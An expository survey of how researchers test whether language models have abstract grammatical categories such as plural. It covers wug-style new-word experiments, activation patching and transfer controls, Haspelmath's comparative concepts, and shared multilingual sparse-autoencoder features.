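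Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In medicine, the difficulty is that nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. But a researcher can run a language model on the same prompt with and without an edit, keeping everything else fixed, so it is often easy to check whether the model would have written "is" without a certain activation. It is harder to link that activation to the concept of grammatical number, because comparing the two runs doesn't establish that the edit removed only number.

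They also audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers in a pilot study, comparing the rung of each method with the rung of the words used to describe its result. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language from a higher rung than their evidence. Most of these were one rung too high, typically when a paper described a patching result by saying that a component "encodes" something. Of all the claims, 12.4% were two rungs too high, as when a probe was the only evidence for "encodes".

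The figure depends heavily on how Joshi and colleagues classified words. They put "encodes", "represents" and "stores" on the third rung, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something. When they stopped counting claims that were too strong only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47%. Language models did the classifying, and the seven that repeated it agreed only moderately. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. Joshi and colleagues say the audit measures how readers might misunderstand the papers and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

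Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, recommend a practice from econometrics. Economists who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the assumptions that would make their evidence sufficient. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions, and list three for patching:

- The components tested include every route by which the cause could act.
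- The patch doesn't activate a route that is normally dormant.
- The measured behaviour really reflects the property in question.

A large effect doesn't show that any of these assumptions is true. Lin and Liu state the general point as "Validation is not identification." In the two-coordinate example, the patch produced the whole predicted effect even though the second assumption was false.

They examined ten prominent papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found none, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find a section in the main text. The case for disclosing these assumptions doesn't depend on either count.

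Lin and Liu want authors to test at least one assumption and say how their conclusion would change if it failed. For example, researchers studying a plural direction in a feed-forward layer could patch the whole layer as well as the direction. If only patching the direction had an effect, they would have good reason to suspect a dormant route. They could still report that patching the direction changes the verb, but not that the model normally uses the direction to choose the verb.

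## Whether the category extends to new words and new contexts

Testing a model on invented words can show that it hasn't just memorized which verb form goes with each noun. If it continues "the blickets" with "are", its choice of verb must depend on something the new word shares with familiar ones, and a general category of plural nouns is a leading candidate. Linguists call a rule productive if it extends to new words in this way.

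### The wug test

The best-known test of productivity comes from Jean Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of a bird-like animal and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two ____." Berko pointed out that a child could have memorized "witches" as the plural of "witch", but not "gutches" as the plural of the made-up word "gutch".

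| Word | Children who gave the right plural |
|---|---:|
| glass (a real word) | 91% |
| wug | 91% |
| lun | 86% |
| kra | 79% |
| tass | 36% |
| gutch | 36% |
| niz | 28% |

Most of the children could form plurals they had never heard. But although 91% knew "glasses", only 36% could form "tasses" from the made-up word "tass". Most of the others confidently repeated the singular, as in "two tass". So these children had a productive rule for adding "-s", but they knew the longer "-es" ending only from particular words. A test using only real words, or only "wug", would have missed this.

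Even "wug" is an easier case than it looks. English doesn't allow an "s" sound directly after a "g", so a child who knows that some kind of "s" is needed will automatically pronounce it as "z". "Kra" was probably harder because both sounds are possible after a vowel, so the child has to know which one marks the plural.

The children who said "two tass" failed to produce the plural ending, but they may still have understood that there were two animals. A new-word test therefore has to match the claim it is meant to support. Writing "blickets" is evidence of a rule for forming plurals, while choosing "are" after "blickets" is evidence about agreement.

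### Teaching BERT a new word

Kim and Smolensky, in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (2021), adapted an experiment on infants. For new words, they used two entries in BERT's vocabulary that never occur in its training text. They trained the model on one sentence for each, such as "A ____ needs two people" for a noun and "She ____ at the group" for a verb. The training could change only the two words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them before BERT processes any context, so everything BERT had already learned about grammar stayed fixed.

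They then gave BERT different sentences with a gap for a noun or a verb and checked which of the two words had the higher probability. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Categories to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% |

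BERT needed an average of 51 passes through its two training sentences to reach these scores, whereas an English speaker who hears "I saw a blick" knows at once that "blick" is a noun. Kim and Smolensky also warned that success is necessary but not sufficient for abstraction. Training might have moved the new word's embedding close to that of a single known noun, so that BERT treated it like that noun. They suggested checking whether a whole region of possible embeddings works equally well.

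In *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023), Misra and Kim found that new words' embeddings moved towards those of known words in the same category during training. Without this training, they also gave new words embeddings sampled from the regions where known nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs lie. BERT scored between 70% and 93% with these embeddings, so it doesn't need to copy one particular noun.

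It is less clear whether BERT has a general category of nouns or relies on similarity to many examples. If BERT treats every point in a region as a noun, the region functions much like a category. The two explanations differ most in their predictions for unusual nouns. BERT should still treat a noun whose embedding lies far from the others as a noun if it has a general category, but not if it relies on closeness to typical nouns.

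### From one kind of agreement to another

French gender provides a stricter test because a noun's meaning usually doesn't reveal it. *Bague* (ring) is feminine and *bracelet* is masculine, and speakers have to learn this from the surrounding words. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, taught models the gender of a new noun through one kind of agreement and tested it through another. The models were an LSTM and a small transformer (the type of network behind most current language models), both trained on 80 million words of French.

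They made each new noun by averaging the embeddings of a masculine and a feminine noun with similar meanings, such as *bague* and *bracelet*. They then updated the model's embeddings once, using between one and ten sentences. These are the LSTM's results after a single sentence:

| Learned from | Tested on | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Article (*le*/*la*) | Adjective (*vert*/*verte*) | 96.5% | 82.4% |
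| Article (*le*/*la*) | Participle (*fixé*/*fixée*) | 97.5% | 90.6% |
| Adjective (*noir*/*noire*) | Relative pronoun (*lequel*/*laquelle*) | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Participle (*brisé*/*brisée*) | Relative pronoun (*lequel*/*laquelle*) | 92.5% | 95.6% |

A noun that starts halfway between masculine and feminine needs only a small change to become either, so the task is easier than learning a word from scratch. But the result still requires the same change to affect different kinds of agreement. If the model had stored a noun's articles and adjectives separately, learning *la* would not have helped it choose *verte*.

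The main weakness is that the update could change the embeddings of every word, not just the new noun. The transformer's embedding for *le* changed considerably even when *le* wasn't in the training sentences. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes to other words' embeddings. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment while updating only the new noun's embedding, as Kim and Smolensky did. They also accept that the models might still use a different mechanism for each kind of agreement.

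Twenty-five native French speakers also took the test and did worse than the models. Their average scores were above 75% when they learned an invented noun's gender from an article, but close to chance on relative pronouns for feminine nouns. French speakers presumably have the category of gender, so a failure on new words can come from the task as well as from a missing category. In this case, the speakers may have relied on how the invented nouns sounded instead of on the example they had just read.

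### What a new word gives away

More recent models do well on the original kind of wug test. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave six models 30 new nouns in each of four languages and compared them with 40 native speakers of each language. The speakers gave the right plural 84.8% of the time in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also scored 100% in English. Excluding BERT, the models were about as accurate as people overall and significantly more accurate in English.

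BERT got almost every answer wrong. For example, it gave "tree" as the plural of "watellite". BERT normally fills a gap with a single entry from its vocabulary, which presumably doesn't include "watellites", so the test format probably explains this failure better than BERT not having learned plurals.

The high scores are also hard to interpret because Pantelidou and colleagues made their new words by changing the first consonant of real ones. A model could therefore form the plurals of "bocket", "rospital" and "watellite" by copying "pockets", "hospitals" and "satellites". Some mistakes suggest this happened. Both people and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", presumably because of "fungi".

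*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) used new words that are harder to copy. In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of an invented verb whose stem changed in an unfamiliar way, such as from *bus-* to *but-*, and had to produce a third form. The 2026 study gave models the same task and found that they learned an irregular pattern of Spanish verbs, but that none of them extended it to new verbs as people do.

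In English, the spelling of a new plural noun also shows that it is plural. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They trained a small model on 16 million words of Wikipedia and tested it on words that never occurred there. The model had to choose between the two sentences in pairs like "the ____ are leaving" and "the ____ is leaving".

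| New word | Right verb | Right choice of "this" or "these" |
|---|---:|---:|
| An artificial symbol without a plural ending | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| The same symbol, with "-s" in the plural | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| Pronounceable words, with "-s" in the plural | 85–87% | 89–91% |

So a model can score fairly well using "-s" alone. The link between "-s" and "are" is a real generalization about English, but the model may connect the two directly, without any category in between.

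One way to test whether a model extends the category of plural nouns to new words is to teach it a new plural that lacks the usual ending, like "sheep" in "those sheep". Oba and colleagues did this by adding up to 100 sentences for each new word to the training text. Some sentences had the same structure as the test sentence, such as "the ____ climb few ladders", where the verb form shows that the noun is plural. These helped the model with number agreement, though slowly. Others gave the evidence in a different structure, such as "each key can open those ____". These rarely helped across the seven grammatical patterns studied.

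The English result seems to conflict with the French study, where learning did carry over from one kind of agreement to another. But the French models were trained on five times as much text and already had an embedding for each new noun that was close to those of real nouns. The model in the English study had to learn the word from nothing while it was still learning the language. It is too early to conclude that larger models can't apply what they learn from "those" to "are".

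### Retrieving examples without generalizing

After learning that balls are round and blocks are square, children come to expect that things with the same name will have the same shape. Psychologists call such a generalization about generalizations an overhypothesis. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small transformers can learn an overhypothesis from text.

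The training sentences used invented words, as in "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." Each of the 32 nouns had its own fixed shape (*mundi* for every blicket), while the words for colour and texture varied. Cacioli trained models with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters in 120 runs, some on texts that removed or disguised the pattern.

The models always preferred the right shape to a wrong one for familiar nouns, and a probe could identify the shapes of these nouns from the largest models' activations with 99.2% accuracy. With new nouns, the models were right 51% to 52% of the time in the main condition, where guessing would give 50%.

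The result for new nouns is weaker evidence than it looks. The model had to give the shape of a noun it had never seen, without any clue to what the shape was. Even someone who knew that every noun has a fixed shape would have had to guess.

In a second, fairer test, Cacioli showed the model one sentence about a new noun, such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing," and then asked about zulls. A model that had learned the overhypothesis should predict that zulls are *sallo*. The correct shape word's average rank among the model's predictions improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But when Cacioli asked about a different new noun after the same sentence, that shape word's rank improved almost as much, to 4.33. The model had become more likely to repeat a shape word it had just read, whatever the noun.

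Even this doesn't show that the model had failed to learn the pattern. Training had never updated the embeddings of the new nouns, and the model's activations for them were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.999, so it could hardly distinguish "zull" from any other new noun. When Cacioli replaced these embeddings with those of familiar nouns, the activations became as distinct as usual. Repeating the one-sentence test with distinct embeddings would help show whether the model failed to generalize or couldn't recognize the word.

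The experiment is more convincing evidence that the models' near-perfect performance depended heavily on a familiar sentence pattern. In one version of the text, some nouns had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape. The models were right about these nouns at least 98% of the time when the sentence had the familiar form, but only 14% to 24% of the time when they had only the noun.

### Changing one example and seeing what else changes

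Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, describe a test of transfer that doesn't need new words. They train a model on a single altered example and measure which other examples it then treats differently. If a model treats several words as members of one category, changing how it treats one of them should also change how it treats the rest.

Rozner and Shain ran an experiment on the ending "-er", which makes nouns from verbs ("teacher") and comparatives from adjectives ("taller"). For instance, they trained RoBERTa-large to write "tall" instead of "taller" in "The man was taller than the boy". They then measured how much more likely the model had become to drop "-er" from other words. The odds rose by a factor of about 5.6 on average for words in the same class. Training on a comparative hardly changed the odds for nouns like "teacher", and vice versa. In a version of the model with random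 weights, the change spread mainly to words that shared a piece of spelling with the trained word, regardless of class.

This is good evidence that the trained model doesn't treat all words ending in "-er" alike. However, the sentences differ too, since "than" often follows a comparative but not a noun like "teacher", so the change may have spread partly through similar contexts.

A second experiment controlled for context more closely. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". Rozner and Shain altered how Pythia-1.4B handled one sentence of this kind, then measured how much the change affected other kinds of sentence with a missing element, such as "Who the man liked was", and almost identical sentences with nothing missing. The words they trained were different from the words they tested. Early in the model's training, the change spread about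 equally to both groups. After roughly 2,000 steps, it spread more to sentences with a missing element.

The method could provide a useful test for plurals. One could train a model once to write "is" after "the keys", then check whether the change extends to phrases without "is" or "are", so that "these women" becomes "this women" or "the poems were" becomes "the poems was". If "you are" also became "you is", the change would have affected more than plural nouns.

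But the test measures how learning spreads, and any of the model's weights can change during the extra training. Rozner and Shain acknowledge that the test doesn't show how a model encodes a distinction or how to steer it. The test can support the claim that a category is general without showing that a particular feature encodes it.

### Moving an internal state to another prompt

To test whether a particular component carries something general, one can move its activation into a different prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this with attention heads that had already passed three other tests. The paper arranges the evidence as a ladder:

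1. **Necessity.** Removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
2. **Decodability.** A probe can tell from the head's activation what the prompt asks for.
3. **Repair.** After the head has been removed, putting its own activation back restores the model's performance on the same prompt.
4. **Transfer.** Putting its activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there.

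Quirke tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on five kinds of simple task: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. A sixth task, recalling facts, was included for comparison. To find the attention heads important to a task, Quirke removed each head and subtracted the greatest damage to any other task from the damage to that task. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, this produced a set of five heads that were clearly selective.

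Probes on these sets of heads identified the type of task in a prompt with accuracies between 76% and 93%. But probes on randomly chosen heads from the same layers did just as well, so decodability was little help in identifying which heads mattered.

The clock-time questions for Qwen looked like an especially good candidate for transfer. They ask what time it is a certain number of hours before or after another time. Removing the five selected heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less probable, while the worst effect on another task was a factor of 1.6. Restoring the most important head's activations over the question repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring them over the answer repaired only 6%. This head seemed to help the model process the question, perhaps by carrying information about whether to add or subtract.

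Quirke then took the head's activations from a question that required addition and put them into a matching question that required subtraction. The log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. On its own, this result looks as if the head had transferred addition.

Quirke's control rules that out by moving activations between differently worded questions that required the *same* operation. The log-probability of the source question's answer still rose by 1.338, although there was no new operation to transfer. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more probable, so the patch had carried general information about the source question. The head is in Qwen's first layer, where it can combine only information about individual words and their positions, so it may have carried little more than which words the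 question contained.

These are the results for some of the other heads:

| Model and task | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama, properties of numbers | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons (one head) | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons (another head) | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 95% | +0.126 |

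(A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than before the damage.) In the last row, the source's answer gained 0.236 relative to the correct answer, but 0.279 when both prompts asked for the same comparison. None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests.

### Could the method have detected a transfer?

A negative result means little if the method can't detect a state that does transfer, so Quirke tested the method on two cases where the answer was known.

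In the first, Quirke averaged Qwen's activations over examples of a task to get a direction for that task, then added it to a prompt that didn't say which task to perform. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 80%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the direction never changed the model's answer to the intended one.

Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times, from different random starting points, to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation in a compact state. In that version, editing the state raised the share of answers that followed the new operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the most effective random edit of the same size. The other two versions had no such state, so Quirke couldn't use them to test the method.

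Neither case matches the main experiment, in which one or a few heads had to override an explicit instruction in a large model. When Quirke moved a head's activations into a subtraction question, the instruction to subtract was still in the prompt, and every other head could still attend to it. If a head carries only part of the choice, the other heads might outweigh its effect. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable state.

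Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Each task had only 25 questions with a fixed wording, and most of the results for attention heads lack confidence intervals. The transferable state might also be in a feed-forward layer, the residual stream or a larger group of heads.

In a further experiment on Qwen, Quirke examined the residual stream on problems of the form (a ± b) × c. A direction clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside the brackets, but adding it while the model wrote its answer produced the other operation's result in 0 of 32 attempts each way, so the true rate is probably below 11%. Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result. On the multiplication problems, however, the edit barely changed the output when made one of the two ways, so that half of the result is weaker evidence.

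### Compositional consistency for internal states

Evans and Osada required a grammatical position to add the same thing to each comparable word. Quirke's test applies a similar requirement to activations. If a head's state means "add", moving it into different questions should change the operation in each of them without carrying over the numbers or wording of the original question. The clock-time head failed because its contribution was unrelated to the difference between addition and subtraction.

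For plural, the corresponding control is to move activations into "the key" from both "the dogs" and "the dog". If the log-odds of "are" rise by 3 with "the dogs" and by 0.1 with "the dog", nearly all of the effect comes from the difference in grammatical number. If they rise by 1.2 and 1.3 instead, the patch has made "are" more probable for some other reason, even though the 1.2 alone would have looked like a success.

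The effect also has to be consistent across words and sentences. When Yao and colleagues patched components in Pythia-1b, the effect was nearly consistent across new words but not across new sentence structures. An adverb before the verb roughly halved it.

New words and internal edits can also be combined in one experiment. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes such a design for the choice between "a" and "an". The design finds a direction in the embeddings that separates words that take "a" from words that take "an", creates new words whose embeddings differ only along that direction, and tests whether the model's choice of article changes accordingly. A version for grammatical number would create nouns that differ only along a proposed plural direction. If a model wrote "are", "these" and "they" for the nouns at one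 end and "is", "this" and "it" for those at the other, it would have to be getting their number from that direction, because it could not rely on spelling or on memory of familiar words.

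## Whether the category is the model's or the analyst's

A feature labeled "plural" could extend to invented nouns, new sentences and several kinds of agreement and still have the wrong label. "Plural" is a term from the grammars of languages like English, and the model's category may have different boundaries. Linguists have a similar problem when they use one term for two languages. Grammars of Russian and Turkish both describe a "dative", but it isn't obvious that the word means the same thing in each.

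### Descriptive categories and comparative concepts

Haspelmath argued that it doesn't, in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in cross-linguistic studies* (2010). The article distinguishes descriptive categories, which belong to one language, from comparative concepts, which linguists create in order to compare languages. Haspelmath (2018), in *How comparative concepts and descriptive linguistic categories are different*, defends the distinction against critics. The argument has four steps:

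1. Tests internal to a language define its categories.
2. The tests differ from one language to another.
3. So linguists can't equate a category of one language with a category of another.
4. To compare languages, they need concepts of their own, which they can apply to every language by the same criteria.

The category of subject illustrates the second step. In Latin, the subject is the noun phrase that has nominative case and agrees with the verb. English nouns have no nominative case, so linguists use other tests, such as which phrase can move in front of "to be". For example, "The dog is in the house" becomes "I believe the dog to be in the house". This test makes "there" the subject of "There are two unicorns in the garden", because one can say "I believe there to be two unicorns in the garden". But "are" agrees with "unicorns", so the Latin and English tests give different answers.

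A comparative concept avoids this because it is defined without language-specific tests. Haspelmath's "dative case" is any marker that can mark the recipient of verbs like "give", if the language marks the thing given differently. Russian, Turkish, Korean and Finnish all have forms that fit this definition, although each form also has uses that the others lack.

The third step would fail if the different tests all detected one underlying thing. A doctor may recognize tuberculosis from an X-ray in one patient and a laboratory culture in another, but both patients have the same disease. Haspelmath accepts this point, so he has to argue that grammatical categories aren't like diseases.

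### Natural kinds

Tuberculosis is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Haspelmath contrasts natural kinds with two other sorts of grouping:

| Sort of grouping | Examples | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural kind | Red fox, gold, tuberculosis | Nature |
| Social category | Boyfriend, office tower, Spanish Feminine noun | The practices of a particular society |
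| Comparative concept | Mountain, planet, dative case | Observers who want to compare things |

Natural kinds and social categories support predictions. Someone who learns that an animal is a red fox can predict much of its behaviour, and someone who learns that the Spanish noun *nariz* ("nose") is Feminine can predict that it goes with *una* and not *un*. Comparative concepts don't support predictions like these. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 in a way that excluded Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed.

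Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky regard categories such as noun and adjective as natural kinds, which children are born ready to use. Haspelmath considers this view coherent but unsupported, because a century of research has produced nothing like chemistry's periodic table. For example, a database of 1,672 languages already contains 2,160 types of sound, and Haspelmath expects further languages to add more. In *Towards standardization of morphosyntactic terminology for general linguistics*, Haspelmath compares the search for natural kinds in grammar to chemistry in the 18th century. If these kinds exist, research will have to discover them, so linguists can't yet use them as research tools.

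Haspelmath concludes that linguists learn nothing about a language merely by putting one of its categories under a general heading. A linguist must already know what a Spanish construction means to call it "progressive", and can't learn from the label how else Spanish speakers use it. This conclusion goes slightly too far, because patterns across languages can make a classification informative. Languages that put the verb before the object usually have prepositions, so knowing the order of verb and object helps predict whether a language has prepositions. But the prediction is only probable, and somebody still has to check it in that language.

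### The critics

Frederick Newmeyer defended universal formal categories in 2007. In a talk, Haspelmath (2007) described the opposing view, that descriptive and semantic categories are enough for comparing languages. *On comparative concepts and descriptive categories* (Newmeyer 2010) replied to Haspelmath's article. According to *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing* (Reiner 2021), the reply discusses semantic roles such as "recipient" at length. Haspelmath's definition of the dative depends on these roles, so if linguists can't identify recipients by the same criteria in every language, they can't identify datives that way either.

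Reiner's own objection is that comparative concepts are categories that apply to more than one language. Reiner treats a category as a set of one or more properties, and says that category B instantiates category A if B has all of A's properties and at least one more. The Russian Dative can mark recipients and has other uses, so it instantiates "dative case", as do the Turkish and Finnish forms. Haspelmath had denied this in 2010 because each form has many additional properties. But under Reiner's definition, an instance must have additional properties, just as a red fox is a mammal with many properties that other mammals lack.

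Haspelmath conceded in 2018 that additional properties don't settle the matter, and relied instead on how linguists define descriptive categories and comparative concepts. They define a descriptive category by the constructions of one language, and a comparative concept by meaning and general properties of form. Reiner replies that two sets can share a property no matter how people arrived at them. In Hawaiian, some words follow the element *ua* more often than they follow *ka*. A linguist would find this class by its distribution, but if all its members turned out to denote events, it would still instantiate a general category of words for events.

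Lander and Arkadiev (2016) also conclude that the two kinds of concept are less distinct than some linguists would like. Reiner seems to be right on the narrow question of instantiation. But a category meets the definition by sharing only the properties that the linguist has put into the general concept. Saying that the Turkish Dative instantiates "dative case" therefore doesn't establish what else the Dative does or where its boundaries lie, and linguists on both sides have to study Turkish to find out.

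Reiner also claims that people create all categories, including natural kinds, which matters more for language models. An observer can group a cat with a fox as mammals or with other animals as predators of birds. Observers choose which groupings to talk about, but some groupings have effects regardless of that choice. If a model writes "are" after certain words because those words share an internal state, that state affects its output whether or not anybody has described it. Haspelmath similarly argues that speakers must have categories of some kind to produce new sentences, even if no linguist has studied their language.

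### When the label and the category differ

The label on a feature usually works like a comparative concept, because someone matched a familiar term to the texts that activate the feature. The label can be accurate as a comparison and still describe the model's own category poorly.

The word for "tall" in Eastern Ojibwa, an Algonquian language of Canada and the United States, shows how an analyst's category can differ from a language's own. To compare languages, Haspelmath defines an adjective as a word that denotes a property and can narrow down what a noun refers to. The word for "tall" fits this definition. But Reiner points out that "I am tall" has the same structure as "I am singing", and "a tall man" the same structure as "a man who is singing", so "tall" is a verb in the grammar of Eastern Ojibwa. Reiner adds that it counts as an adjective only if the definition allows extra grammatical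 material, since "a tall man" is literally "a man who is tall". With the same allowance, the English noun "beauty" would also be an adjective, because of phrases like "women of beauty".

"Plural" is a safer term than "adjective". Haspelmath lists it among the terms that linguists can apply to different languages without much trouble. But even these terms can mislead. "Second person" is also on the list, and the polite German pronoun *Sie* means "you" but takes the same verb form as the German word for "they".

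To discover which category a model has, researchers need cases where the possible categories differ. Here are some for number:

| Phrase | Form of the noun | Form of the verb | More than one thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English "the keys" | Plural | Plural | Yes |
| English "the scissors" (one pair) | Plural | Plural | No |
| English "the furniture" (several pieces) | Singular | Singular | Yes |
| Turkish *üç kitap*, "three books" | Singular | Singular | Yes |
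| Standard Arabic *kutub*, "books" | Plural | Feminine singular | Yes |

(Turkish has a plural, *kitaplar*, but doesn't use it after a number. In Standard Arabic, plural nouns for things normally take feminine singular agreement.)

A feature for the noun's form should be active on "keys", "scissors" and *kutub*, one for plural agreement only on "keys" and "scissors", and one for quantity on everything except "scissors".

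The model's category may also match none of the columns. In that case, Haspelmath's point about prediction provides a useful test, because a category that belongs to the model should predict how the model treats its members. Suppose that researchers compare a feature with a dictionary on 1,000 nouns, with these invented results:

| | Nouns | Feature predicts the model's verb | Dictionary predicts the model's verb |
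|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature and dictionary agree | 940 | 930 | 930 |
| Feature and dictionary disagree | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 978 | 942 |

The dictionary's label correctly predicts the model's verb 94% of the time, but on the 60 nouns where the dictionary and the feature disagree, the verb matches the feature four times as often as it matches the dictionary. The feature's boundary therefore describes the model's category better, and examining those nouns could suggest a better name for it. Showing that the feature helps produce the verb would still require an intervention.

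Researchers can't run this comparison until they define the label. Haspelmath says a comparative concept needs necessary and sufficient conditions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a case falls under it. Feature labels such as "plural nouns" rarely come with such conditions, so if "scissors" activates the feature, one reader may count it as a success and another as an error.

### One feature for many languages

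Haspelmath's question applies directly to a model that handles several languages, which could have a separate plural category for each language or one for all of them. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, looked for shared categories in two models with 8 billion parameters each. Llama-3-8B was trained on text that was over 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages, including Arabic, Turkish, Hindi and Chinese.

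The study used sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have marked the grammatical properties of each word according to a common scheme. The method had four main steps:

1. For each language and each concept, such as plural or past tense, train a linear probe on the activations from the middle of the model, added up over the whole sentence. Leave out concepts that the collection marks in fewer than six languages.
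2. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the same layer.
3. Estimate how much each of the autoencoder's features affects each probe's output, and list the 32 most influential.
4. For each concept, measure how far the lists for different languages overlap, as the number of features they share divided by the number of different features they contain.

The overlap was as high as 50%. For two languages, that would mean their lists shared about 21 of 32 features. The autoencoder had about 32,768 features, so two lists drawn at random would share 0.03 features on average. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Aya gave largely the same results as Llama, so the sharing doesn't seem to require a model trained mostly on English.

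Random lists are too easy a comparison, because the probes may share features that have little to do with the concept. Summing activations over a sentence gives larger totals for longer sentences, which also more often contain a plural. A feature that tracked length could therefore help the plural probe in every language. But it should also help the probes for most other concepts, and Brinkmann and colleagues found an average overlap of only 13.9% between different concepts. Length or something like it may explain part of the sharing across languages, but probably not most of it.

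The overlap between singular and masculine was much higher, at 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that mark both at once, such as the French *il* ("he"). If so, some of these features may represent "masculine singular" as one category, for which the annotation scheme has no single label. A "singular" probe may also rely on plural features being inactive, in which case its list would include those plural features.

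A more serious problem is that Brinkmann and colleagues trained the autoencoders on The Pile, which is mostly English text. An autoencoder trained on little Turkish is unlikely to learn features for categories peculiar to Turkish. It will approximate Turkish activations with features learned from English and leave the rest in the reconstruction error. The features would then look more widely shared across languages than the model's categories are.

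Brinkmann and colleagues checked how well the autoencoder worked for other languages. They replaced Llama's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived, on a scale where 1 is all of it. The score was 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. The autoencoder therefore captured most of the information used for prediction in each language, but it missed more in Turkish and Chinese, which are less like English and where separate categories would be most likely. The similar results for Aya don't remove this doubt, because its autoencoder was trained on the same text.

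### Ablation and translation

Brinkmann and colleagues next ablated features to see which the probes needed. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual features in Llama reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64%, so those features accounted for most of the drop.

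Part of this result follows from how the features were chosen. Every feature was listed because it influenced a probe, and the top quarter was selected partly by the strength of that influence, so removing those features was bound to do a lot of damage. The more informative result is that the probes depended much less on features listed for only one language.

Both figures measure the probes' accuracy, not the model's. Llama might still have chosen the right verbs after the same ablation by using information the probes did not use. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the text the model generated.

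They therefore also tested the model's output by having it translate between English, French, German and Turkish. For each of three concepts (number, gender and tense), they chose one multilingual feature whose activity was easy to interpret. While the model wrote the translation, they set this feature to a multiple of its highest normal value, trying several multiples to find the one that worked best. If changing the number feature worked as intended, a sentence about one scientist would become a sentence about several.

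To score the results, they gave the model the translations written with and without the edit, as ordinary text, and checked whether the probe's label changed. They used 64 examples per setting. Changing a single feature often changed the label, though for some concepts it often didn't. The labels for other concepts rarely changed, so the edits were fairly specific.

This is better evidence than the ablations, because the edit was no longer active when the probe labeled the translations. Any change in the label had to come from the words the model had written. The experiment also tested the features on a task that wasn't used to find them. If the same feature can make a translation plural in both French and Turkish, it has some effect that isn't tied to one language's endings.

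But on more natural sentences, the edits sometimes failed or produced nonsense, and Brinkmann and colleagues had to adjust their strength for each concept and language, often using values higher than any the model normally reaches. The experiment therefore shows that one feature can control number in several languages, but not that the model ordinarily uses it to do so.

### What the annotation scheme decided in advance

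The study used a separate probe for each language, so the lists of features might not have overlapped at all. The overlap is therefore a real finding about the model and its autoencoder, and it counts against the idea that the model has an entirely separate grammar for each language.

However, the probes could return only the annotation scheme's labels, so no result could have shown that the model categorizes number differently from the annotators. If the model groups the Turkish for "three books" (*üç kitap*) with the English plurals, the Turkish probe's training would have counted this as an error, because *kitap* is singular in form. Testing the shared plural feature on such phrases would be simple and would show whether the feature follows the noun's ending or the number of things.

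Gender would be an even better test, because nouns with the same meaning often have different genders in different languages. The word for "sun" is feminine in German (*die Sonne*) and masculine in French (*le soleil*), while the word for "moon" is masculine in German (*der Mond*) and feminine in French (*la lune*). A shared "feminine" feature might be active on *Sonne* and *lune*, which would suggest an abstract category that covers the feminine nouns of each language. Or it might be active mainly on words for women and girls, which are feminine in most languages with gender because of their meaning.

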